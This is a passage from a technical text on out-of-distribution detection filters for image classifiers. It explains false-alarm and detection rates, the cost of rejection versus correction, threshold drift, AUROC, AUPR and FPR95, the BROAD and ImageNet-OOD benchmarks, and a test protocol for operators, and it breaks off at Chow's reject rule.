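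None of these methods guarantees a detection rate, because the rate depends on shifted images the operator has not seen. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that clean examples alone are not always enough to learn detection, even when the clean and foreign distributions do not overlap. They also prove that detection can be learned under further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between clean and foreign images, but an operator cannot check such an assumption before the images arrive.

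### When the test shows no false alarms

Suppose the filter flags none of the 1,000 images in the second clean set. If its true false-alarm rate is $q$, this result has probability $(1-q)^{1000}$. It drops to 5% at $q = 0.299\%$, so the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For $n$ images with none flagged, the limit is close to $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who see reports of operations without complications.

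A false alarm rate of 0.3% can still matter, since it means 300 false alarms a day if the filter sees 100,000 clean images. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest of 1,000 calibration scores, the filter flags none of the calibration images by construction, but it may still flag up to 0.3% of later clean images.

### Clean accuracy with rejection and with correction

What a false alarm costs depends on the response. Write $a$ for the false-alarm rate, $p$ for the classifier's accuracy on the clean images that pass the filter, and $t$ for its accuracy on the flagged clean images after correction (in these formulas, $t$ is not the threshold). Two further terms come from research on classifiers that may withhold an answer. Coverage is the share of images that get an answer, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those images. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017)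 defines coverage in the same way but counts errors instead of right answers. On clean images:

- rejection has coverage $1-a$ and selective accuracy $p$, so the share of all images that get a right answer is $(1-a)p$;
- correction answers every image and has an overall accuracy of $(1-a)p + at$.

For example, a classifier without a filter might label 9,500 of 10,000 clean images correctly. The filter flags 500 images, including 400 that the classifier would have labeled correctly, which leaves 9,100 correct labels among the 9,500 unflagged images. If a translator then changes the flagged images, the classifier labels 350 of them correctly.

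| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered images | Right answers, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Reject | 9,500 | 9,100 | 400 | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Correct | 10,000 | 9,450 | 550 | 94.5% | 94.5% |

Rejection raises accuracy slightly, to 95.8% on the accepted images, but it withholds 400 right answers to avoid 100 wrong ones. Reports should also give the coverage, the share of images accepted, because accuracy alone doesn't show this loss.

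Selective accuracy rises in the example because the classifier is less accurate on the flagged images (80%) than on the rest. If the filter had flagged 500 clean images at random, the classifier would have got about 475 of them right. Selective accuracy would have stayed at 95.0%, and only 90.25% of all images would have received a correct answer.

The gain in selective accuracy depends on the detector. It is larger with MSP because MSP tends to flag images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *ImageNet-OOD* that, on ImageNet classifiers, the maximum logit ranked more misclassified clean images as clean than MSP did, although both ranked the foreign images almost identically.

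*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of trading off coverage against error rate. One sets a maximum error rate and maximizes coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and minimizes the error rate. Tolerating a false-alarm rate of 5% fixes the coverage of clean images at about 95% but doesn't limit the error rate, so the operator has to measure selective accuracy separately, with labelled images.

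The loss from correction depends on how well the classifier would have done on the flagged images without it. If $b$ is that accuracy, the unfiltered system has an overall accuracy of $(1-a)p + ab$, and correction changes it by

$$a(t-b) = 0.05 \times (0.70 - 0.80) = -0.005,$$

which is the half point between 95.0% and 94.5%. There is no loss only if $a = 0$, because the filter flags no clean images, or if $t \ge b$, because the classifier does at least as well on the flagged images after correction as before. The published claim that a translator trained on known shifts preserves clean accuracy exactly needs either $a = 0$ or $t = b$.

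A small test cannot establish either condition firmly. Even if the filter flags none of 1,000 clean images, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%, which would lower accuracy by up to 0.3 points if correction caused every flagged image to be misclassified. If the filter flags 5% of the 1,000 images, the estimate of $t$ rests on 50 images, and a single image changes it by two points. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the answers are the same, since a translator that makes 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right changes 40 labels without changing accuracy.

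### What fewer false alarms cost in detection

Raising the threshold reduces both losses, but the filter then misses more shifted images. Suppose clean and shifted scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The detector then has an AUROC of 92%, which would be a good result on many benchmarks.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
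| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% means the filter wrongly flags four fewer clean images in every hundred, but it also misses more than 25 additional shifted images in every hundred. To detect 95% of shifted images, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.36, and the filter would then flag 36% of clean images. Real scores are distributed differently, so the operator has to measure this trade-off on images from the intended use.

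The results can be much worse than in this example. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, note that thresholds accepting 95% of clean images can let through 60% to 96% of foreign images on the OpenOOD benchmark. Their method lets through at most 5% of foreign images and accepts as many clean images as that limit allows, so the operator can no longer choose in advance what share of clean images to reject. Because the foreign images are unknown beforehand, the method needs experts to judge images during use and updates the threshold from their answers.

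### How many flags are shifted images

The detection and false-alarm rates do not show how often a flag is right. That also depends on how common shifted images are. If a share $\pi$ of all incoming images is shifted and the filter detects a share $d$ of them, the share of flags that are shifted images is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming images are shifted, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The filter flags 90 of the 100 shifted images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged images are shifted. With rejection, a person would look through all 585 to find the 90 shifted images, and with correction, the translator would change more than five clean images for every shifted one.

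A better detection rate hardly helps. If the filter caught all 100 shifted images, the share of flagged images that are shifted would rise only to 17%. For that share to reach half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% with detection still at 90%. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to disable or ignore such a system, according to *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas lecture.

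Benchmarks can make this problem look small because they contain so many foreign images. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), all the tests had one foreign image for every five clean ones. At that ratio, 78% of the images flagged by the example filter would be foreign.

Total error can be misleading when shifted images are rare. Garov and Chaudhuri define it as the weighted sum $(1-\pi)a + \pi(1-d)$, which is 5.05% in the example. A filter that never flags anything has a total error of only 1%, because it errs only on the shifted images. Total error is therefore useful only if missing a shifted image is about as harmful as a false alarm.

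When a shift is very rare, a small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate creates a large uncertainty about whether a flagged image is really shifted. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a test for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one newborn in 250,000. The test had given no positive results in 13,000 babies when the daughter of one of the researchers tested positive. She certainly had the disorder if the test had no false positives, but the probability was 1.7% if the false-positive rate was at its 95% limit of 3/13,000. The researchers combined the 13,000 negative results with a prior estimate that one healthy baby in 1,000 would test positive. This gave an estimated false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and a 5.3% probability that she had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy.

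An operator can also directly limit the share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues do this for batches of images with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all $m$ images in the batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. On average over calibration sets and batches, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flags are false. In a batch of 10,000 with a limit of 10%, flagging 100 images requires p-values of at most 0.001. With 1,000 calibration images, only images that score higher than all of them qualify. When shifted images are rare, flagging them therefore requires much smaller p-values, and a detector that cannot produce such p-values will flag few images or none.

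### Drift of the threshold

The guarantee on false alarms holds only while new clean images resemble the calibration images. They may stop doing so when a camera lens gets dirty, a software update changes the image compression, or winter replaces summer. Strictly speaking, the new images are shifted, but an operator will see the extra flags as false alarms if the classifier still gets these images right and the operator still wants answers for them.

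Some detectors react strongly to harmless changes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the ostrich, with its confidence falling only from almost 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, energy, ReAct and ViM (a detector that combines features and logits) each ranked the photograph as cleaner than more than 99% of a set of foreign images. After the zoom, this fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.4% for ReAct and 61.6% for ViM, while the top softmax probability still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of them. This is a single image, but if a new camera zoomed in on every scene, a threshold set on the old camera's images could produce many more false alarms without any change in the animals.

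The false-alarm rate can also change when the mix of classes changes, even if the images in each class look the same as before. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces this to differences between classes. Suppose a filter with a single threshold for CIFAR-10 flags 2% of clean vehicles and 7% of clean animals. Four of the ten classes are vehicles, so a balanced calibration set gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If animals make up 90% of the images in use, the rate rises to 6.5%, which adds 150 false alarms per 10,000 clean images.

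Setting a separate threshold for each class reduces this effect. But the true class is unknown once the filter is deployed, so the filter has to choose the threshold by the predicted class. Each threshold is also estimated from fewer images. With 1,000 calibration images split among ten classes, each class has only about 100, and its true false-alarm rate varies around a 5% target with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

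The simplest warning of drift is a change in the flag rate, the share of incoming images that the filter flags, since the operator can compute it without labels. Its expected value is $(1-\pi)a + \pi d$. In the example with 1% shifted images, this is 5.85%, or 585 flags a day at 10,000 images a day. If the images are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 23, so a day with fewer than 515 or more than 655 flags is worth investigating. Successive frames from one camera are similar, which makes the count vary more, so it is safer to base the limits on counts from normal days.

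A high flag rate can come from more shifted images or from more false alarms. If the number of flagged images rises to 700 a day, the share of shifted images may have grown from 1% to about 2.4%, or the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 6.2%. About 30% of the flagged images are shifted in the first case and about 13% in the second, so a person who looks at 100 randomly chosen flagged images can usually tell the cases apart. Missed images are harder to monitor. In the original example, 10 shifted images pass the filter each day among 9,405 clean ones, so a person would have to check about a thousand passed images to find one.

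If the false-alarm rate has risen, the operator should collect new images, have people confirm that they are clean, and repeat the calibration. Raising the threshold until the flag rate returns to its old value would be a mistake, because the extra flags may come from shifted images. If many kangaroo images began to arrive, for example, a higher threshold would let more of them through.

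## Measuring a detector on different kinds of shift

A detection rate applies to one threshold and one set of shifted images. To compare detectors, researchers usually report measures that summarise many thresholds. They also have to decide which images a good filter should flag, and both choices affect which detector looks best.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

In a finite test, AUROC is the share of pairs of one shifted and one clean image in which the shifted image has the higher OOD score, with ties counting half. Without ties, for clean images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and shifted images $u_1, \dots, u_m$, the formula is

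$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{(i,j) : s(u_j) > s(x_i)\}}{n\,m}.$$

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the share of pairs.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each score five clean and four shifted images:

| | Clean scores | Shifted scores | AUROC | Shifted images caught with no false alarm | Shifted images caught with one false alarm |
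|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.85 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 | 85% | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.17, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 85% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

With detector A, one shifted image scores higher than all five clean images and the other three score higher than four of them, so A ranks 17 of the 20 pairs correctly. Detector B also ranks 17 pairs correctly, but it misses fewer shifted images if the operator accepts no false alarms. A's threshold then has to be 0.85 because one clean image scores unusually high, and the filter misses three of the four shifted images. B's threshold can be 0.35, and the filter misses only one.

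The gap between AUROC and detection rate can be much larger. If 6% of clean images score higher than every shifted image and the other 94% score lower than every shifted image, the AUROC is 94%. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold lies among the scores of that 6%, so the filter catches no shifted images.

FPR95 is the share of shifted images that pass when the filter accepts 95% of clean ones. It is 100% in the example with an AUROC of 94%. Because FPR95 describes a single operating point, it is useful to an operator who tolerates a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but it does not show how the filter performs at a rate of 0.1%.

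AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are shifted, and recall is the detection rate. A common way to compute AUPR is to lower the threshold past one shifted image at a time and average the precision over these steps. For detector A the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 80%. For B they are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 4/7, which average 89%.

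AUPR also depends on how common shifted images are in the test. If the test includes ten copies of every clean image, A's AUPR falls to 42% and B's to 78%, while both AUROCs stay at 85%. Two AUPR values are therefore comparable only if their tests have the same proportion of shifted images and treat the same kind of image as positive.

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, leave out FPR95 and AUPR because they consider them redundant with AUROC. The examples above show that these metrics are not always redundant. The paper's results, discussed below, show how well detectors rank images but don't give operators a detection rate.

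### Three conventions for a correct flag

All these measures require a list of images that the filter should flag. Researchers use three conventions, which give different lists for the same test images:

| Image | Classifier's label | Flag any shifted image | Flag only unknown classes | Flag the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer in daylight | deer | pass | pass | pass |
| Deer in daylight | horse | pass | pass | flag |
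| Deer at dusk | deer | flag | pass | pass |
| Deer at dusk | horse | flag | pass | flag |
| Kangaroo | deer | flag | flag | flag |

Generalized ODIN (Hsu et al.) follows the convention that a detector should flag any shifted image. Most papers test only unknown classes, so their results don't depend on whether a detector should flag a known class in unfamiliar conditions, such as the deer at dusk. Full-spectrum testing adds covariate-shifted images to the test and counts them as in-distribution. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD (2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, includes such a test. ImageNet-OOD (Yang et al.) reports that detectors did significantly worse on it than on OpenOOD's traditional test.

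The third convention depends on the classifier. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, call it model-specific OOD detection, and others call it failure detection. Averly and Chao argue that the other two conventions rest on extreme assumptions about the classifier. Flagging every covariate-shifted image makes sense if the classifier mislabels all of them, and passing every one makes sense if it labels all of them correctly.

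Real classifiers are somewhere in between. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of images correctly, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP classified 60.6% correctly. Rejecting all these images would discard many correct answers, while accepting them all would let many errors through.

Counting every shifted image as one the detector should flag can also make a better system look worse. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, MSP let through 71.6% of ImageNet-R for the ordinary network and 92.3% for the CLIP network, which is much worse detection by this measure. But the CLIP network also classified many more of these images correctly, so part of the difference consists of correct answers that an operator would want to keep.

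Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that researchers often justify OOD detection by the need to catch a classifier's errors, then test whether the detector recognises out-of-distribution images. In such a test, a detector gets credit for passing a clean image even when the classifier mislabels it. Testers may also disagree about whether a covariate-shifted image counts as out-of-distribution. If a classifier for apes and bears receives an ape of a species absent from the training images, one tester may call it an outlier and another may not, but both can check whether the classifier answered "ape".

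Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors by the error rate on answered images, averaged over all thresholds. No method from the literature beat MSP across the whole range of shifts. On clean images from wildlife cameras, a convolutional network averaged an error rate of 6.2% with MSP and 9.0% with the maximum logit. The maximum logit did slightly better when a classifier for house numbers received CIFAR-10 photographs, at 5.2% against 5.5% for MSP. Other detectors were mainly useful when the foreign images had little in common with the classifier's task.

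Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector. They simulated one from the known source of each test image, so it flagged every foreign image and no clean ones. They tested it on 27 foreign datasets with two kinds of network. Even on unknown classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it passed every clean image that the classifier got wrong. On corrupted and adversarial images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

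The share of errors caught depends on how many out-of-distribution images the test contains, and it can be much lower in use than in the test. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 incoming images show unknown classes, and that the classifier mislabels 5% of the other 9,900, which are clean. A perfect out-of-distribution detector catches the 100 errors on unknown classes but misses the 495 errors on clean images, so it catches 17% of all errors.

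One objection to the failure-detection convention is that some covariate shifts destroy the evidence for any answer. Guérin and colleagues raise it themselves with a photograph of a dog that they brightened until it was unclear whether it still showed a dog. A classifier with ten classes that guesses on such images will be right about one time in ten. If the detector flags one of these lucky guesses, failure detection counts the flag as a mistake, although nobody should rely on the answer.

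A classifier can have low accuracy on shifted images that still contain enough information to identify the class. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that under the strongest Gaussian noise they tested, a ResNet-50 classified only 5.7% of images correctly, but a vision transformer classified 42.9% correctly. A better way to check whether the information is gone is to ask people to label the shifted images without seeing the originals. If they cannot recognise any class in an image, the tester can count a flag on it as correct whatever label the classifier gives.

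### The response determines the convention

A flag on a blurred deer that the classifier labels correctly is an error if the filter rejects images, because the system loses a correct label. If the filter corrects images instead, the flag is harmless as long as the classifier still labels the image "deer" after correction. Suppose the filter flags 100 blurred photographs, of which the classifier labels 70 correctly. Rejecting them discards 70 correct labels and prevents 30 wrong ones. Correcting them is useful if it raises the number of correct labels to 85, even though the classifier already labelled most of them correctly, and harmful if it lowers the number to 60.

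Failure detection therefore suits a rejecting filter best, except on unreadable images. For a correcting filter, the tester should score each flag by whether correcting the image helps or harms the classifier's answer. Counting every flag on a covariate-shifted image as correct is a reasonable approximation if correction rarely makes a right answer wrong. Images from unknown classes need a separate count because correction cannot help with them.

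The convention of flagging only unknown classes suits systems that collect images of new classes in order to learn them, rather than input filters. Yang and colleagues mention such systems. A person sorting the flagged images for one of them has no use for a photo of a deer at dusk if deer is already a known class, even if the classifier got it wrong.

The choice of convention can also affect the threshold. Averly and Chao set it so that the filter accepts 95% of the clean images that the classifier gets right, instead of 95% of all clean images. Misclassified clean images tend to have higher OOD scores, so the threshold can be lower. With a ResNet-50, all five detectors in their study then let through fewer images from unknown classes, and MSP improved most. The filter flags more clean images, but the classifier mislabels many of the additional ones.

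### Five kinds of shift in BROAD

BROAD, the benchmark that Guille-Escuret and colleagues introduced, tests whether detectors that do well on unknown classes also respond to other shifts. ImageNet supplies the clean images, and twelve datasets cover five kinds of shift:

- Unknown classes come from three collections of photographs: iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.
- Adversarial images come from two attack methods, PGD and AutoAttack. The researchers ran each attack against a ResNet-50 and against a vision transformer, then gave all the images to both classifiers.
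- Synthetic images come from two image generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, which produced 25 images for each ImageNet class.
- Corrupted images are ImageNet photographs with defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow or a change in brightness, all at the highest strength in a standard collection.
- Multi-label images are 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes.

The multi-label images test a case that the other conventions leave out, in which all the objects belong to known classes but one label cannot describe the picture. In the researchers' example, a system for detecting dangerous objects labels a photograph of a knife and a hat as "hat".

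The table gives AUROCs in percent for the vision transformer. It includes two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one using the last layer and one averaging the distances from all layers.

| Detector | Unknown classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Multi-label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
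| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

ViM separates unknown classes from clean images very well but is only slightly better than guessing on adversarial images. Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers greatly improves detection of adversarial and corrupted images. But this method's AUROC on multi-label images is 26.1%, so it usually gives a clean photograph a higher OOD score than one with two objects. Either detector's results on unknown classes would not have led an operator to expect these failures.

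The averages within each column hide some large differences. ViM's 56.9% on adversarial images combines three results between 61% and 70% with 26.7% for the PGD attack on the vision transformer itself. The transformer classified fewer than 1% of those images correctly, so the filter failed on the images it was most important to reject. MSP's AUROC on this attack was almost the same, at 26.6%, which is consistent with Hein and colleagues' finding that an attack can raise confidence above its usual level on clean images.

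A low AUROC isn't always a problem for a filter that rejects images. ViM's AUROC was only 46.9% on BigGAN images, compared with 75.2% on Stable Diffusion images. But the transformer labelled 86.3% of the BigGAN images correctly, about the same share as for clean photographs, so rejecting them would mostly discard correct answers. An operator who wants to exclude synthetic images for other reasons would still need a better detector.

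The multi-label photographs come from COCO, not ImageNet, so a detector might have recognised the source instead of the second object. A control test used 2,000 other COCO photographs with only one of the relevant classes in each. On these, ViM's AUROC fell from 68.5% to 57.1%, and most other detectors also came close to 50%, which is chance level. The second object therefore explains most of the detection.

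### Detecting shift and detecting error in BROAD

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested whether the detectors find the classifier's errors. They compared corrupted images that the classifier got wrong with clean images that it got right. With the vision transformer, ViM's AUROC rose from 79.8% to 91.6% and MSP's from 78.6% to 95.8%. Detectors that were good at finding corrupted or adversarial images were usually also good at finding the errors among them. The researchers conclude that there may be no need to trade one goal for the other.

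That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The error test leaves out corrupted images that the classifier gets right, which a rejecting filter should pass. A detector that flags everything blurred can do very well in this comparison while rejecting many images that the classifier gets right. Detecting shift also differs from detecting errors on clean images. MSP distinguished the transformer's right answers from its errors with an AUROC of 89.2%, while the Mahalanobis detector that uses all layers reached only 54.9%.

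### Combining detectors for several shifts

Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several detectors because different detectors fail on different shifts. They computed each detector's scores on 45,000 held-out ImageNet images, kept the correctly classified images and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of ten normal distributions, to their scores. The ensemble's OOD score is high when a new image has an improbable combination of detector scores. For example, an image's top probability and feature distance might each be ordinary but rarely occur together on clean images. The method needs no foreign images for training.

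On the vision transformer, the ensemble averaged 84.4%, 6.9 points more than the best single detector. It rarely came first on a particular kind of shift, but it never did as badly as the single detectors did at their worst. On the ResNet-50, the improvement was small. The paper reports a gain of 4.04 points by comparing the ensemble's average of 73.87% with ReAct's 69.83%. But SHE, another detector in the same comparison, averaged 71.93%, so the gain over the best single detector was 1.94 points.

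These ensembles took about 11 times as long as a single run of the classifier. A faster ensemble of only MSP, the maximum logit, energy and the two Mahalanobis scores added 25% to the transformer's running time and 19% to the ResNet-50's. It averaged 82.7% on the transformer and 72.3% on the ResNet-50. The fast ensemble seems worth the extra time for an operator who expects several kinds of shift and uses a similar transformer. On the ResNet-50, it was only 0.3 points better than SHE alone, which took almost no extra time.

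### ImageNet-OOD and contaminated test sets

Photographs from another collection usually differ from the clean images in more than their classes. The photographers may have used other cameras, chosen other scenes or framed objects differently. A detector may therefore separate the two collections mostly by these differences rather than by the unknown classes.

Foreign test sets can also contain known classes by mistake. Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet class. Another benchmark uses "basin" as an unknown class, but many of its pictures are indistinguishable from those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class. When a detector correctly passes such an image, the test counts it as a miss. If 10% of the supposedly foreign images are clean, even a detector that separates the two kinds perfectly will get an AUROC of about 95% and an FPR95 of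 9.5%. Differences of one or two points between good detectors mean little on such a test.

ImageNet-OOD is an attempt to avoid both problems. It contains 31,807 images of 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's usual thousand classes come. The images therefore come from the same collection process. Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous classes in several steps:

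1. They removed the thousand known classes and all classes above or below them in WordNet, the dictionary that organises ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes the known class "ice cream".
2. They removed all living things because the dictionary's categories overlap. Its "herbivore" class contains cattle, a known class, but the dictionary does not connect the two.
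3. They removed classes that could count as unusual examples of a broader known category. If a classifier learns only dogs and vehicles, it may effectively separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a known animal with an unfamiliar appearance.
4. They spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand that people can distinguish from the known ones, then six hours removing mislabelled images.

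The result is a cleaner test of unknown objects, but it says little about unknown animals. The kangaroo could not appear in it.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, an older test set from a different source, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points in average AUROC, and another detector, ASH-B, beat MSP by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM and MSP tied at 79.8%, ASH-B was 0.3 points lower, and the best detector led MSP by less than one point. Much of the apparent progress on unknown classes therefore seems to have come from detecting differences in style or source.

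### Stronger reactions to style than to class

A direct comparison of sketches with ImageNet-OOD supports this explanation. The sketches show known classes and the ImageNet-OOD photographs show unknown ones, so a detector of unknown classes should score the photographs higher. None of the nine detectors did so in more than half of the sketch-photograph pairs. ViM did so in 31.8% of pairs and MSP in 46.4%.

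Yang and colleagues used the renditions in ImageNet-R to test whether sketches are easier to detect because they are less like ImageNet photographs than the unknown objects are. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, ViM, energy and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily than the unknown objects, but the difference for MSP was not statistically significant.

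Another experiment tested the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no distribution, so the AUROC should be about 50% on every test set. It was close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but higher on blurred images and lower on noisy ones. Some of the response to blur therefore comes from the images and the network's architecture rather than from training on clean images.

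A filter that rejects images also discards many that the classifier labels correctly. In the next table, each detector's threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each detector then rejects from ImageNet, from the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and from ImageNet-R.

| Detector | Correct clean images rejected | Correct corrupted images rejected | Correct renditions rejected |
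|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

MSP and ViM differ by about four points on clean images but by more than 30 on corrupted ones. A test without covariate shift would barely show the larger gap, but an operator whose camera often produces blurred pictures would notice it immediately. Even MSP rejects more than half of the corrupted images that the classifier labels correctly, and 18% is a high false-alarm rate for clean images.

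### Near and far OOD

Researchers often divide foreign images into near and far OOD. Near images resemble the training data and are supposed to be hard to detect, while far images are supposed to be easy. In the example of apes and bears, Jaeger and colleagues call a meerkat near, because it is another animal, and a photograph of a house number far. They criticise the usual meaning of "near" because tests of near OOD often leave out cases such as a known ape in unfamiliar conditions, which is even closer to the training images.

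Difficulty also depends on the classifier. In BROAD, MSP with the ResNet-50 reached 88.3% on iNaturalist but only 28.6% on ImageNet-O, although both datasets are supposed to show unknown classes. ImageNet-O consists of images selected to be hard for such networks. With the vision transformer, MSP reached 82.3% on the same dataset. A label such as "near" therefore does not predict how well a particular filter will work.

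Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of industrial products, with foreign marks such as ink. A mark was often easier to detect if its colour resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink than on black ink. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice somebody in a black gorilla suit.

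Red and black marks might also have differed in size or position, so the researchers recoloured colour charts in the skin photographs while keeping their texture. To see how the appearance of the relevant region affects detection, they also darkened the heart in chest X-rays, trained new classifiers on those images and tested them with artificial squares.

Detectors that use feature distances lost more performance than detectors that use the classifier's confidence. The proposed explanation is that colour changes move the features in directions where clean images already vary widely, and the Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight. Removing them from the features reduced the effect for several detectors. Colour charts that covered a large part of the image were easy to detect in any colour, so the effect concerns marks that are harder to detect. Testing a filter for medical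 or industrial images with ink marks of one colour may therefore not show how well it detects the same marks in another colour.

### A test protocol for a filter

An operator can measure a filter for a particular use as follows:

1. Decide what happens to flagged images. For each test image with a known class, record whether the classifier's answer is right. If the filter corrects images, also record whether the answer is right after correction.
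2. Collect clean images and a separate group for each kind of shift expected in use. Vary the strength of a blur and the colour of a mark, and include unknown classes that resemble the known ones. Keep at least one kind of shift out of all decisions about the detector and its settings.
3. Ask people to label the shifted images without seeing the originals or the OOD scores. Move images of known classes out of the unknown group, and mark pictures with several known objects or no recognisable class.
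4. Set the threshold on separate clean images and use it unchanged for every group.
5. Count flags separately for right and wrong answers in each group. With 200 images and a detection rate of 75%, chance alone gives a margin of about six points either way, so small groups cannot decide between similar detectors.
6. Test MSP on the same images with the same false-alarm rate. Compute its probabilities with 64-bit numbers, because rounding can make many confident answers tie at exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for finding errors was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers.
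7. If somebody might attack the system, include attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who defeated detectors by adapting the attack to them.

The following invented results come from a filter with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Group | Images | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 35 of 950 | 15 of 50 |
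| Known animals at dusk | 200 | 40 of 140 | 45 of 60 |
| Unknown animals | 200 | none possible | 110 of 200 |

These counts give the detection and false-alarm rates under all three conventions, with the same images flagged each time. If every shifted image should be flagged, the detection rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If only unknown animals should be flagged, the rates are 55% and 11%. If the classifier's errors should be flagged, they are 55% and 7%.

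An operator can estimate the filter's effect in use by weighting each group's results by how often such images arrive. If 95% of 10,000 daily images are clean, 4% show known animals at dusk and 1% show unknown animals, the filter flags about 700 images. Rejecting them withholds about 410 right answers and 290 wrong ones, while about 410 other wrong answers still pass.

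## Rejecting flagged images

Rejecting an image creates extra work even if the classifier's answer would have been wrong, because someone has to look at the image or take another photograph. A good reject rule weighs this work against the harm of a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs $c$. If the top class is right with probability $p_{\max}(x)$, answering has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}(x)$. The system should therefore answer only if this is at most $c$:

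$$p_{\max}(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

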